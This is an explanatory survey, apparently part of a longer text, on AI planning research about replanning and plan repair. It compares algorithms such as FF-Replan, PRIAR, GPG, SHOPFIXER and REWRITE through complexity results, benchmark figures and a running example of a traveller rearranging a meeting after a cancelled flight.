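The box problem suits FF-Replan because a wrong turn only causes delay. In the travel problem, the most likely result of each attempt is that nothing happens, so the first version finds no plan that reaches the goal. Both versions are weak on the tyre problem, where a flat tyre on the route without spares ends the attempt. The first version plans as if tyres never go flat, and the second picks the outcome in which they don't, so neither favours the safer route.

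FF-Replan did not enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues ran it on the competition's problems. The version with all outcomes had the highest success rate in five of the nine domains and the second highest in the other four, but its solutions could be long. In the ordinary blocks domain, its successful attempts took an average of 73 actions, compared with 37 for a planner that succeeded every time.

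Yoon and colleagues attributed these results partly to the speed of classical planners and partly to easy problems. For instance, the 2006 version of the exploding blocks was much more forgiving than the 2004 one. They suggested that future organisers use a replanner to check that their problems really require reasoning about probabilities. The scoring also did not depend on how much the plan changed along the way. That makes sense for a simulated truck that nobody is waiting for, but the competition therefore provides no evidence about how much trouble constant replanning would cause people like Ana.

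### Risks that replanning cannot undo

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when ignoring probabilities does harm. According to a summary by treszkai (2018), in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, three conditions must hold. There must be more than one way to reach the goal, the agent's choices must affect which way it takes, and the agent must be able to make a dead end (a state from which the goal can't be reached) less likely by choosing a different action. Problems with ordinary blocks fail the third condition, since an agent can always pick up a block it has dropped.

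In Little and Thiebaux's smallest example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, and someone will certainly put the ladder back. Or the person can climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The most likely outcome of climbing is a safe descent, so the first version of FF-Replan plans as if climbing always works. Climbing down is also quicker than waiting for the ladder, so the agent climbs. The second version finds the same shortest plan. Both versions would replan after an unexpected outcome, but replanning can't help after a fatal fall.

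One remedy is to give each outcome a weight equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln *p*. Adding these weights corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the one whose whole sequence of outcomes is most likely. With these weights, climbing down has a weight of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and calling for help has a weight of −ln 1 = 0, so the agent calls for help.

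But this fails on other problems, because it judges an action by a single sequence of outcomes. Suppose action A reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end. Action B has three equally likely outcomes, and the agent can reach the goal with certainty from each. A costs −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 and B costs −ln (1/3) ≈ 1.10, so the agent chooses A, although B always lets it reach the goal.

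SIPE and IPEM repair the old plan instead of making a new one, but they also plan as if actions work as described, so they too could send the person down the wall. To avoid the fall, an agent must consider the risk before it acts.

Considering every risk in advance takes too much computation on large problems. In *Short-Sighted Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Trevizan and Veloso describe several planners that consider only some risks. FF-Hindsight randomly samples possible futures, solves each one with FF, and combines the costs to estimate how good a state is. RFF starts with a plan for the most likely outcomes and adds responses to other outcomes until the probability of having to replan is below a chosen limit. Trevizan and Veloso's own planner, SSiPP, considers all outcomes up to a chosen number of actions ahead and uses an estimate beyond that, so the agent can carry out at least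 that many actions before it has to replan. In their tests, SSiPP did at least as well as the best competition winner on 81.7% of the problems.

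## How repair algorithms change a broken plan

SIPE selected from a fixed set of repair actions, and O-Plan had ready-made repairs for particular mishaps. Other researchers looked for general procedures for choosing what to remove from any broken plan and filling the gap. These procedures differ in how they find the part to change and in what counts as a repair, so they can produce different plans after the same cancelled flight.

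### Removing actions and planning again

Many planners start with an empty plan and only ever add to it. Such a planner can add F2 to the trip but cannot take F1 out. In *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning*, van der Krogt and de Weerdt therefore add a second operation, "unrefinement", which removes actions. Their template for a repair program is a loop:

1. If no plan can satisfy the current constraints, report failure.
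2. If the current plan solves the problem, return it.
3. Otherwise, either remove something or add something. This usually produces several candidate plans.
4. Record the step, pick a candidate and return to step 1.

The record keeps the program from looping, a safeguard that SIPE lacked. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt give the example of a driver who finds a flat tyre before a meeting. If there is time to change the tyre, the program only needs to add actions. Otherwise, it has to remove the drive and add a taxi ride. O-Plan's ready-made repairs only add actions, so they cannot fix every failure.

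The template does not specify which actions to remove. A plan with five actions has 31 possible sets of actions to remove, and one with 50 has more than 10<sup>15</sup>. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt consider only groups of actions at the edges of the plan, which they call removal trees. Each group starts with an action that uses a fact from the initial state, or with one that produces a goal or an effect nothing else uses. In the first round, a group contains only that action. In each later round, the group grows by one causal link, forwards to the actions that depend on it or backwards to the actions it depends on. The program merges overlapping groups.

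For each group, the program uses the planner's own heuristic to quickly estimate how much work it would take to complete the plan if that group were removed. Some heuristics cannot handle a plan with gaps, so the program treats each remaining fragment as one large action. The planner then takes the plan with the lowest estimate and completes it in the usual way.

In the trip to meet Ana, every action either uses a fact from the initial state or produces a goal. The first round therefore has five candidates, each with one action missing. Four of them still contain F1, so the planner cannot complete them. The fifth removes F1 and keeps the bus, the check-in, the reservation and the message. The program combines these four into one large action that starts at the destination airport. Only a flight is missing, and the planner adds F2.

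But suppose the only later flight lands at the city's other airport, which has a direct train to the hotel. The sensible repair is to remove both the flight and the bus, but the program never tries this. In the second round, it groups neighbouring actions in pairs, and because the pairs overlap, it merges them into one group containing the whole plan. The program can then only keep the bus and add a transfer between the airports, or start from scratch.

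Van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe a similar weakness. A robot has a plan to carry a ball from A to B, and then the destination changes to C. If the program keeps the plan and adds the trip from B to C, it needs three new actions, for a total of six. If it first removes the delivery to B, it needs four new actions, which make up the whole plan. The program chooses the six-action plan because three actions are easier to add than four.

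If every round fails, the program eventually removes the whole plan, so it can still find any plan that the planner could find from scratch. The program does not guarantee that the new plan is short or close to the old one. The heuristic can also choose a bad starting point. On one delivery problem, the planner backtracked 228 times when repairing the plan and 45 times when planning from scratch.

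Another program, SPA, removes planning decisions instead of groups of actions. Hanks and Weld (1995), in *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, designed it to work with the same kind of planner that builds its plans. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt explain that SPA undoes one decision at a time, each time trying every way forward except the one it has just undone, so it never examines the same plan twice.

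### Following the broken links

PRIAR, the program described in Kambhampati and Hendler's *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse* (1992), uses causal links to decide what to remove. It stores a plan as a task hierarchy, and each link lists an effect separately from the condition it satisfies because the two can differ. For every task, PRIAR also records what the actions under that task provide to the rest of the plan and what they need from it.

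When something changes, PRIAR compares the links with the new situation. The repair depends on what is wrong with the link.

| Problem | Example from the trip | PRIAR's repair |
|---|---|---|
| The plan no longer needs a link | Ana has already found out which room it is | Remove the message, and any action that served only the message |
| A goal has no link | The traveller now also needs a projector | Add the task "get a projector" |
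| A condition has become false, but the agent can restore it | The hotel booking has lapsed | Add the task "make the booking valid" |
| A condition has become false, and the agent cannot restore it | The airline has cancelled F1 | Go back to the task whose method needed the condition and choose another method |
| A result is available without the planned steps | A colleague has already reserved the room | Remove the reservation, unless something else needs it |

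Before making one of these changes, PRIAR checks whether another fact can support a failed link. In an example from Kambhampati and Hendler, an action needs a number greater than 7, and the number has dropped from 10 to 8. Since 8 still meets the requirement, PRIAR leaves the plan as it is.

In the cancelled flight example, suppose the task "get to the hotel" consists of "fly to the city" and "get from the airport to the hotel". The planner chose F1 for the first and the bus for the second. The traveller cannot make the airline run the flight, so PRIAR removes F1 and marks "fly to the city" as a task that needs a new method. It keeps the link to the bus, so the new flight should still arrive at the usual airport.

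The ordinary planner then completes the marked tasks. When there are several options, PRIAR estimates how many links each would break and how hard those links would be to repair, and ranks the least disruptive option first. F2 breaks no links. A flight to the other airport would break the link to the bus, and PRIAR would have to add the task of getting to the usual airport. The planner can still abandon that attempt and try something else.

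PRIAR also reuses actions that the agent has already executed. If an accident undoes an earlier result, the steps that first produced it may work again, so PRIAR starts with the whole original plan, not just the remaining steps.

PRIAR finds the faulty links and marks the repairs in time polynomial in the length of the plan. Completing the marked tasks is ordinary planning and can take exponential time. Kambhampati and Hendler argue that the marking stage removes nothing that is still usable and introduces no new faults. Because the planner can backtrack past the old plan, PRIAR can solve every problem that the planner could solve from scratch. But Hanks and Weld note that PRIAR is harder to evaluate formally than SPA because its plans and links are more complicated.

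PRIAR does not guarantee a good plan. Kambhampati points out in *A Theory of Plan Modification* that the links record why a plan works but not why it was better than the alternatives. Kambhampati and Hendler give the example of a traveller who plans to catch a flight and buy a newspaper at the airport. If the traveller no longer needs to fly, PRIAR removes the flight but keeps the trip to the airport, because it still provides a newspaper.

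PRIAR also treats each failure as a one-off accident. If a greasy block keeps slipping from the robot's fingers, the links show only that the robot is not holding the block, so PRIAR will plan to pick it up again each time.

### Replanning a gap and searching nearby plans

A repair program can also work without a hierarchy by keeping the two ends of the plan and replacing the middle. GPG, by Gerevini and Serina, works this way, and van der Krogt and de Weerdt used it for comparison. It divides a broken plan into three parts. The head contains the actions that the agent can execute from the current state. The middle runs from the first inconsistent action to the last. The tail contains the actions that will reach the goal once the middle is fixed. GPG discards the middle and looks for a plan that leads from the end of the head to the start of the tail. If it finds none, it widens the gap and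 tries again, until it finds a plan or has discarded all of the old one.

When the airline cancels F1, the head is empty, the middle is the flight, and the tail is everything else. GPG has to find a way from home to the destination airport, and F2 provides one. If the only later flight goes to the other airport and nothing connects the two airports, this first attempt fails. GPG then widens the middle to include the bus, which lets it look for any route from home to the hotel. It finds the repair that the removal trees missed, which uses the flight to the other airport and the train.

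But a single gap can include actions that would still work. If the airline cancels F1 and someone also takes the room for 14:00, the gap runs from the flight to the reservation, so GPG discards the bus and the check-in, even though both could follow a new flight. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt saw something similar in delivery problems where the only change was a few extra packages. Their own program could keep the whole plan and add the new deliveries, while GPG removed quite a few actions first.

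LPG-adapt, which Fox and colleagues used in their study of plan stability, repairs a plan through small changes rather than by filling a single gap. It is based on LPG, a local search planner. LPG keeps one plan that may contain flaws, such as an action with an unmet precondition, and reduces them mainly by adding or removing an action. LPG-adapt starts this search from the old plan, and Fox and colleagues designed it to favour plans close to the old one. In the trip, the first flaw is that F1 is not operating. Removing F1 leaves the bus ride with no arrival before it, which is another flaw, and adding F2 fixes that.

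Local search doesn't compare all possible plans, so it can stop at a working repair even when another is closer to the original plan, and it cannot prove that a problem has no solution.

The original LPG-adapt handled changes to the initial state or the goals but not failures partway through the plan. In *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, Goldman, Kuter and Freedman work around this by giving the program the current state as a new initial state and the actions not yet executed as the old plan.

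### Three definitions of repair in a task hierarchy

When a plan is repaired, the new actions must reach the goal. If the plan is hierarchical rather than a list of actions, a repair algorithm also needs a rule for whether the new actions must follow the methods in the hierarchy and whether the actions already executed count. Zaidins and colleagues proved in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* that three recent programs differ on this.

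SHOPFIXER, by Goldman and colleagues, works with SHOP3, a hierarchical planner that plans tasks in the order the agent will execute them. Whenever SHOP3 adds a task to the plan, SHOPFIXER stores causal links for the task's preconditions, indexed by fact. If a disturbance makes a fact false, SHOPFIXER looks up that fact to find the first action or method that relied on it. It then jumps back to the point where the planner chose that step, updates the state and plans from there. This skips decisions unrelated to the failure. SHOPFIXER may reconsider earlier decisions, but it never changes actions the agent has already executed.

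For the cancelled flight, SHOPFIXER looks up "F1 operating", goes back to "fly to the city" and chooses F2. In the version Goldman and colleagues describe, it also discards the old steps for tasks after the repaired one under the same method. It therefore has to plan "get from the airport to the hotel" again, and could choose a taxi even though the bus still works.

Goldman and colleagues argue that SHOPFIXER returns only correct repairs and finds one whenever its definition allows one. It sometimes does unnecessary work because the links do not capture every detail of complicated preconditions. If the hotel accepts either a passport or a driving licence at check-in, SHOPFIXER stores a link for only one of them. If it stores the link for the passport and the traveller loses the passport, it will treat the check-in as broken even if the traveller still has a licence. SHOPFIXER also cannot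 handle changed goals.

IPyHOPPER stores no causal links and relies on a simulator to predict what actions will do. When an action fails, it returns to the task that produced the action and tries the other methods for that task. If none works, it moves one level up the hierarchy. Once it finds a replacement, it simulates the rest of the plan. If a later action fails in the simulation, it starts another repair there.

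Zaidins and colleagues illustrate this kind of double failure with their own example of a cancelled flight. A traveller has checked in a bag and is waiting for food in an airport restaurant when the flight is cancelled. The best repair would be to finish and pay for the meal, leave the bag with the airline, take another flight to the same airport, and keep the train and the hotel, but all the remaining flights arrive after the last train has left. IPyHOPPER would replace the flight, find in simulation that the traveller misses the train, and then repair that part of the plan too.

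IPyHOPPER undoes its most recent decision first, even if an earlier one caused the failure. This adds little time on small problems, but on large ones the algorithm can run out of time.

Höller and colleagues developed a method, which Zaidins and colleagues call REWRITE, that turns repair into a new planning problem for an ordinary hierarchical planner. The method changes the description of the last executed action so that the disturbance becomes one of its effects, and requires the new plan to begin with exactly the actions the agent has already executed. The planner then builds a complete plan from the top task down. REWRITE has no mechanism for keeping the rest of the old plan, so the new plan may differ from it in every step the agent has not yet taken.

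REWRITE's requirement about executed actions makes it reject some repairs that SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER accept. Suppose one method for making a trip is to check in a bag, go through security and board a flight, and another is to go to the station and take a train. The airline cancels the flight after the traveller has gone through security. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER can treat the flight as a failed attempt and start the train method, so the complete plan is to check in a bag, go through security, go to the station and take the train. REWRITE rejects this plan because no method produces that sequence.

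The same thing happened in a simulated satellite mission. An instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had calibrated it and turned towards its target. The obvious repair was to calibrate it again, but the methods allowed a second calibration only after an observation, so no valid plan contained two calibrations in a row. REWRITE could not solve the problem, while the other two programs repeated the calibration.

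REWRITE is more permissive in another respect, because it can count steps already taken as part of a different method. Suppose two methods for reaching Ana's city both require the traveller to be at home and begin with a ride to the central station. One continues with a train to the airport and a flight, and the other with a long-distance train. If the flight is cancelled when the traveller is already at the station, REWRITE can count the ride as the first step of the second method and continue with the long-distance train. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER can't use the second method, because they would have to start it from the current state and the traveller is no longer at home.

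IPyHOPPER checks only whether each action is possible, while SHOPFIXER also checks whether the preconditions of the methods still hold. If the planner chose the bus because no trains were running, and trains later start running, IPyHOPPER keeps the bus and SHOPFIXER replaces it.

| Does the program allow this? | SHOPFIXER | IPyHOPPER | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a half-finished task again with another method | Yes | Yes | No |
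| Counting executed actions as the start of another method | No | No | Yes |
| Keeping a future step when the reason for its method has gone | No | Yes | No |

Zaidins and colleagues proved that IPyHOPPER can in principle produce every repair that SHOPFIXER can. REWRITE and SHOPFIXER can produce some of the same repairs, but each can also solve problems that the other cannot.

The right definition depends on what the methods are for. Goldman and colleagues concede that REWRITE's approach is arguably more correct, because it fully respects the task hierarchy, but say its restrictions could equally be called counterintuitive. There is little reason to forbid a traveller who has gone through security from taking a train if the methods only describe ways to reach a goal. But if they express rules, such as a safety procedure that forbids two calibrations in a row, a repair that ignores them may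 be worse than no repair.

### Finding the closest plan

None of these programs guarantees the smallest possible change. The usual measure of change is the action-set distance, which is the number of actions found in only one of the two plans. For an old plan π and a new plan π′, it is

*D*(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|,

where the first term counts the old actions missing from the new plan and the second counts the new actions missing from the old one. Repeated actions count separately. Replacing F1 with F2 gives a distance of 2. The next-day trip, in which all five actions change, has a distance of 10.

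Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, presented the first method guaranteed to find a plan at the minimum distance from the old one. The method translates the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem in which a plan's cost equals its distance from the old plan. An existing planner that finds a minimum-cost plan therefore finds the closest plan.

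The translation replaces the original costs and adds a few artificial actions.

| Action | Cost | In the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Use an action from the old plan, up to as many times as it occurs there | 0 | Bus, check-in, reservation, message |
| Use an action that is not in the old plan | 1 | Flight F2 |
| Use an old action more often than the old plan does | 1 | A second bus ride |
| Declare the new plan finished | 0 | Once, after the message |
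| Give up an old action | 1 | Flight F1 |

The planner would not incur the cost of giving up an action unless it had to. The translation therefore adds a "dealt with" fact for each action in the old plan and makes all these facts part of the goal. Using the old action makes its fact true at no cost, and giving it up makes the fact true at a cost of 1. The planner can give up actions only after marking the plan as finished, when it can no longer add real actions. Counters track how often the planner has used each old action.

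Switching to F2 carries a penalty of 1 for adding the new flight and 1 for dropping F1, which gives the distance of 2. The next-day trip adds five actions and drops five, for a total of 10. If a flight to the other airport and a train were the only way to arrive in time, the planner would add two actions and drop two. It would find this repair without having to guess how much of the plan to remove.

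The translated problem has a solution exactly when the original one does, and it grows only in proportion to the size of the original problem and plan. The translation also works with several old plans. The planner's first action selects one of them without penalty, and the solution with the lowest penalty is the plan closest to any of the old ones.

The guarantee holds only if the planner finds an optimal solution, which can take too long on large problems. A faster planner that accepts any reasonably good solution will still return a valid plan, but it may not be the closest one to the old plan. The old plan also becomes less useful as the situation changes more, because the planner keeps trying to reuse actions that no longer help.

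An optimal solution is optimal only by this measure. The translation discards the original costs, so a seat on F2 counts the same as a seat on another new flight at a tenth of the price. The measure also ignores order, so a plan with the same actions in a different sequence has a distance of zero. Every action has the same weight, so changing the time that Ana was told counts the same as changing the bus.

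## Whether repair is cheaper and keeps more of the plan

People who favour repair usually claim that it takes less computation than replanning from scratch and that it changes less of the plan. These claims are separate, because a program could find a new plan quickly by throwing away most of the old one, or it could search for hours to find the smallest possible change. Fox and colleagues found support for both claims in 2006, but a theoretical result from 1995 had already ruled out any guarantee that repair is faster.

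### Repair in the worst case

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, compared the difficulty of two questions. PLANSAT is whether a planning problem has any solution. MODSAT is whether a new problem has a solution that keeps at least *k* steps of a plan that solved an old problem. For example, after the airline cancels F1, can the traveller still meet Ana with at least four of the five original actions? The answer is yes, because the traveller can use F2 instead.

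Nebel and Koehler proved that MODSAT is at least as hard as PLANSAT. The two questions are the same when the old plan is empty and *k* is zero, so a program that can answer every MODSAT question can also answer every PLANSAT question. The argument also works for any restricted class of problems, such as those in which every action has only one effect.

In general, MODSAT is no harder than PLANSAT either. Both are PSPACE-complete, which means that they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems. The two questions are also equally hard in every restricted class where planning is PSPACE-complete or NP-complete. (An NP-complete problem is one where checking a proposed solution is easy, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find one.)

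Repair normally starts from a plan that almost works rather than an empty one, so Nebel and Koehler looked at old and new problems that differ in a single goal fact. They proved that if planning is PSPACE-hard or NP-hard, changing a plan to achieve one more goal fact is too, even if the program may discard any amount of the old plan. The proof starts with an empty plan and no goals, then adds goal facts one at a time, repairing the plan after each. For the trip, the program would first repair the empty plan so that the traveller reaches H1, then so that the room is also reserved, and finally so that Ana also knows about it. A problem with 50 goal facts takes 50 repairs, so if each repair were easy, planning from scratch would be easy as well.

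(This result measures difficulty against the size of the problem and ignores the length of the old plan. Otherwise, repairing an exponentially long plan could count as easy simply because reading it takes so long.)

### The cost of keeping as much as possible

Requiring the program to keep many of the old steps can make repair harder than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler proved that for one class of problems, planning takes polynomial time but this kind of repair is NP-complete.

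Requiring a planner to keep part of an old plan can make planning harder, as an invented example shows. Suppose an old plan closes two doors, one on the left and one on the right, in each of 20 rooms, and no action can reopen a door. The new goals require at least one open door in every room. They also include a list of conditions such as "the left door in room 1, the right door in room 5 or the left door in room 9 is open". A planner that can ignore the old plan simply leaves every door open. But if it may drop at most 20 of the 40 closing actions, it has to leave exactly one door open in each room and choose the doors so that all the conditions hold. This is the satisfiability problem from logic, which is NP-complete, with each room representing a true-or-false variable. Nebel and Koehler's proof has the same structure. Their result still holds if the old and new problems have the same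 initial state and differ in one goal fact.

The proof applies to repairs that keep the surviving steps in their old order. Nebel and Koehler could not find a similar case for repairs that may reorder the steps, and the action-set distance ignores order. Minimising that distance is still difficult, because if the old plan is empty, the distance is the length of the new plan, and the closest plan is the shortest one. Finding the shortest plan can be much harder than finding a plan at all. When the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, for example, finding a plan takes polynomial time, but finding the shortest is NP-hard.

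Finding the largest reusable part of the plan first and then filling the gaps doesn't help either, because finding that part is itself PSPACE-hard. PRIAR marks its repairs in polynomial time, so Nebel and Koehler concluded that it could not be modifying plans minimally, although Kambhampati and Hendler had said it did. They thought that keeping as much of the plan as possible makes sense only if there is a penalty for dropping steps already planned, and that if the only aim is to save time, the agent should reuse whatever is convenient for its planner.

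### Why repair can still save time

Worst-case results describe the hardest problems in a class. A repair program could fix 99 out of 100 plans disrupted by cancelled flights in a second each and take as long as planning from scratch on the other one. Its worst case would be no better than the planner's, but it would still be very useful.

Nebel and Koehler expected savings of this kind. They cite Tom Bylander's result that modifying a plan for a similar problem is in some sense more efficient on average than planning from scratch, although they found his assumptions questionable. They also describe manufacturers who plan production of a new product by editing the plan for a similar one. This works because similar designs need similar production steps, but in general planning, a small change to the problem can require a completely different plan.

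Nebel and Koehler's own experiments had mixed results. They tested SPA, Hanks and Weld's program, by giving it old plans for building towers of various heights and having it plan a tower of eight blocks. When all the blocks started on the table in both the old and new problems, reuse never took longer than planning from scratch. When some blocks started on top of others in both, modifying the old plan sometimes took more than five times as long as making a new one. Nebel and Koehler had switched off SPA's special rules for block problems, which would have made it much faster.

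SPA also spent a lot of time matching blocks in the old plan to blocks in the new problem. Any program that takes old plans from a library has to do this matching, and the general task is NP-hard. Repairing a plan during execution avoids this work, because a plan like the traveller's already refers to the right hotel and the right Ana.

### Measured speed

Fox and colleagues found LPG-adapt more efficient than replanning from scratch on problems that changed before execution began, and Tewari notes that its advantage grew with problem size. This is plausible if the work needed to repair a plan depends mainly on how much of it the change broke, while the work needed to replan depends on the size of the whole problem.

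Goldman and colleagues disrupted plans partway through execution, using 70 problems from three standard domains: Openstacks, where a factory fills orders for several products; Rovers, where vehicles collect data on another planet; and Satellite, where satellites take pictures. They ran each problem ten times with a random disruption that broke the rest of the plan, such as a failed shipment, a lost rock sample or a camera that needed recalibrating.

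Goldman and colleagues' program SHOPFIXER repaired plans made by the hierarchical planner SHOP3 faster than SHOP3 replanned. SHOPFIXER depends on causal links that SHOP3 must store while it makes the original plan, so repair could have moved work into the original planning. The researchers therefore timed the original planning with and without storing these links, and found that storing them added little time.

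The results for LPG were less clear. Repair was clearly faster in Openstacks, where planning could take a long time. In Rovers, planning was so quick that repair could save almost no time. Repair and replanning both took 0.02 seconds on 17 of the 20 problems, and the results for Satellite were essentially the same.

In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Zaidins and colleagues used the same three domains to compare SHOPFIXER with the two other hierarchical repair programs, IPyHOPPER and REWRITE. Each program received 50 disrupted plans per problem and had five minutes per plan. The table shows how many cases each program solved (its coverage).

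| Domain | SHOPFIXER | IPyHOPPER | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (1,000 cases) | All solved | All solved | 60–85% solved, depending on the problem |
| Rovers (1,000 cases) | 35 failures, 3 because time ran out | 97 failures, 78 because time ran out | 99 failures, 2 because time ran out |
| Openstacks (1,500 cases) | All solved | 72–100% solved, depending on the problem; all failures because time ran out | All solved |

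When REWRITE failed, it had nearly always proved that no repair met its strict definition. IPyHOPPER's failures were mostly timeouts. IPyHOPPER was usually the fastest of the three in Satellite and Rovers because it does little preparation, but SHOPFIXER did better on difficult problems because it can jump straight back to the decision that caused the failure.

REWRITE was often the slowest of the three programs. It rebuilds the whole plan and must also reproduce the actions already executed, so it does more work than an ordinary replanner. A program can therefore count as plan repair and still save no time. However, Zaidins and colleagues warn against reading much into REWRITE's speed, because its inventors had not yet tried to make it efficient and the team had to write its own version. The team also included developers of the other two programs, SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER. The study did not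 test ordinary replanning, so its results don't show whether any of the three programs is faster than replanning from scratch.

Saetti and Scala tested the most demanding kind of repair, which finds the plan closest to the old one. They took problems from seven domains of the 2018 International Planning Competition and changed the initial state of each by carrying out one, two or five random actions. They then ran the same planners on two versions of each changed problem, the original and one translated into a search for the closest plan, with a 30-minute limit.

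Delfi1, a planner that guarantees optimal solutions, solved 243 of 318 cases by replanning and 229 by repair. Repair did slightly better with two planners that accept any reasonably good solution. Lama solved 263 of 348 cases by repair and 247 by replanning, while BFWS solved 175 by repair and 173 by replanning. Plain A\* search also solved more cases with repair, because it could try the old actions first at zero cost.

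Delfi1's results varied widely between domains. In Agricola, based on a board game about farming, replanning solved 39 cases and repair solved 14. In Spider, a card game, replanning solved 29 and repair solved 41. Delfi1 usually examined fewer states when repairing, but it spent a long time preparing the translated problem before searching. Larger changes also affected repair more than replanning. Both approaches solved 82 of 106 cases after one random action, but after five actions replanning solved 79 and repair solved 71.

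These figures are compatible with the theory that keeping old steps can make a problem harder. When Delfi1 replans, it has to find an optimal plan, which is also demanding. The experiment compares this search with the search for the plan closest to the old one, and an agent that would accept any working plan could need much less time than either.

### Measured similarity

Fox and colleagues called the similarity between an old plan and its replacement "plan stability", a term borrowed from control theory. They argued that stability is valuable because observers and cooperating agents rely on predictable behaviour, and because people find consistent behaviour easier to follow. But they measured only the plans, so the next-day trip has an action-set distance of 10 whether or not anyone is waiting at the hotel. None of the later experiments included another agent that relied on the plan either,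 so they measured how much of a plan changes but not how much trouble the change causes.

Repair kept much more of the plan in the 2006 study. Tewari cites figures from DriverLog-Time, a domain where drivers deliver packages by truck and actions take different amounts of time. Repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, compared with 66.0% for replanning.

Goldman and colleagues confirmed the advantage for disruptions during execution, but with a different measure. Besides ignoring order, they object, the action-set distance counts replacing a drive in truck 1 with the same drive in truck 2 as much as replacing it with a boat trip. They prefer the normalized compression distance, which treats the plans as text:

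NCD(*x*, *y*) = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

Here *C*(*x*) is the size of plan *x* after compression by a program like those that make zip files, and *xy* is the two plans joined together. The distance is close to 0 if *y* repeats most of *x*, because compressing both then takes little more space than compressing one, and close to 1 if the plans are unrelated. By this measure, repaired plans were closer to the originals than new plans were, with both SHOP3 and LPG.

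The compression distance also has a weakness, because a small change in a plan's text can have a large effect. Changing "tell Ana to come at 14:00" to "tell Ana to come at 15:00" alters one character, so the distance between the two plans is very small, even though the later time may make Ana miss a train.

Saetti and Scala used the action-set distance. The table gives the average distance from the old plan on problems that the planner could solve both by repair and by replanning. When repairing, Delfi1 was guaranteed to find the closest plan, but Lama was not, and Saetti and Scala stopped it after its first search.

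| Domain | Delfi1, replanning | Delfi1, repair | Lama, replanning | Lama, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricola | 30.0 | 5.7 | 49.2 | 8.7 |
| Caldera | 4.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Data-Net | 8.9 | 1.8 | 107.2 | 53.5 |
| Nurikabe | 14.9 | 3.7 | 65.5 | 13.5 |
| Settlers | 8.9 | 2.1 | 110.0 | 88.4 |
| Spider | 36.1 | 11.8 | 324.4 | 245.1 |
| Termes | 29.1 | 0.7 | 604.7 | 1,160.2 |

Delfi1's repairs must be at least as close to the old plan as its new plans are, since its repair finds the minimum distance. The table shows how much replanning changes unnecessarily. In Caldera, the minimum distance was zero, so the old actions still solved all of these problems. Replanning gave an average distance of 4, equivalent to swapping two old actions for two new ones, because the planner was not set up to favor the old actions. An agent that first checked whether its plan still worked could often have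 avoided this without any repair algorithm.

More surprisingly, in Termes, where a robot builds towers out of blocks, Lama's repairs were almost twice as far from the old plan as its plans from scratch were. Saetti and Scala suggest that the old plans were too long to give the search useful guidance. The penalties for changing the plan make a difference only if the planner finds a solution with low penalties, and Lama's first solution had very high ones.

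A plan that stays closer to the original can have a higher cost, but neither Saetti and Scala nor Goldman and colleagues report the costs of the repaired plans. Their experiments therefore don't show how much keeping more of the original plan adds to the cost.

Saetti and Scala also checked how close LPG-adapt comes to the minimum. LPG-adapt could handle only three of the seven domains because the other four have actions whose effects depend on the situation. Each program had up to 30 minutes per problem.

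| Domain | Solved by LPG-adapt | Solved by Delfi1 | Distance, LPG-adapt | Distance, Delfi1 (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricola | 16 | 14 | 126.5 | 14.5 |
| Data-Net | 48 | 48 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Termes | 54 | 35 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In Termes, LPG-adapt solved many more problems, and its repairs were almost as close to the old plan as possible. In Agricola, its repairs were nearly nine times as far from the old plan as necessary. They were also much further from it than the plans Delfi1 produced by replanning from scratch, which had an average distance of 30, although the two averages may cover different problems.

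## Why a similar plan can still break commitments

Two new plans can be equally close to the old one and affect other people very differently. After the airline cancels F1, the traveller could change the trip to meet Ana in either of these ways:

| Original plan | Same-day revision | Next-day revision |
|---|---|---|
| take flight F1 | take flight F2 | take flight F3, next day |
| take the airport bus | take the airport train | take the airport bus |
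| check in at hotel H1 | check in at hotel H2 | check in at hotel H1 |
| reserve a room for 14:00 | reserve a room for 14:00 | reserve a room for 11:00, next day |
| tell Ana to come at 14:00 | tell Ana to come at 14:00 | tell Ana to come at 11:00, next day |

Each revision drops three of the old actions and adds three new ones, so both have an action-set distance of 6. In the same-day revision, Ana takes the train she has paid for and learns from the message that the room is in a different hotel. In the next-day revision, her ticket is for the wrong day. A program that minimises the action-set distance scores the two revisions equally.

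Even the tie depends on how the actions are written. If the reservation and the message named the hotel, the same-day revision would change all five actions and have a distance of 10. The program would then choose the next-day revision and waste Ana's ticket.

### Commitments as goals

In 2005, William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argued that commitments are the real reason to constrain a new plan. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, contrast this with Fox and colleagues' view that plan stability is the main reason. Talamadupula and his co-authors thought many planning researchers assumed the difference mattered little, because a method that achieves one aim would roughly achieve the other.

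A new plan that is almost the same as the old one will probably keep most of the old plan's commitments. But Talamadupula and colleagues argue that most unexpected changes in the real world make it impossible to keep large parts of the old plan. The planner then has to choose which parts to give up, and similarity to the old plan is a poor guide to that choice.

They define replanning as planning from the current state to the current goals under constraints that come from the old plan. Different constraints give three kinds of replanning.

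| Kind of replanning | What the old plan contributes | In the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Nothing | Any way of meeting Ana this week will do |
| Similarity | One constraint for each old action | Take the bus, check in at H1, and so on |
| Commitments | One constraint for each fact that others rely on | Meet Ana at 14:00 |

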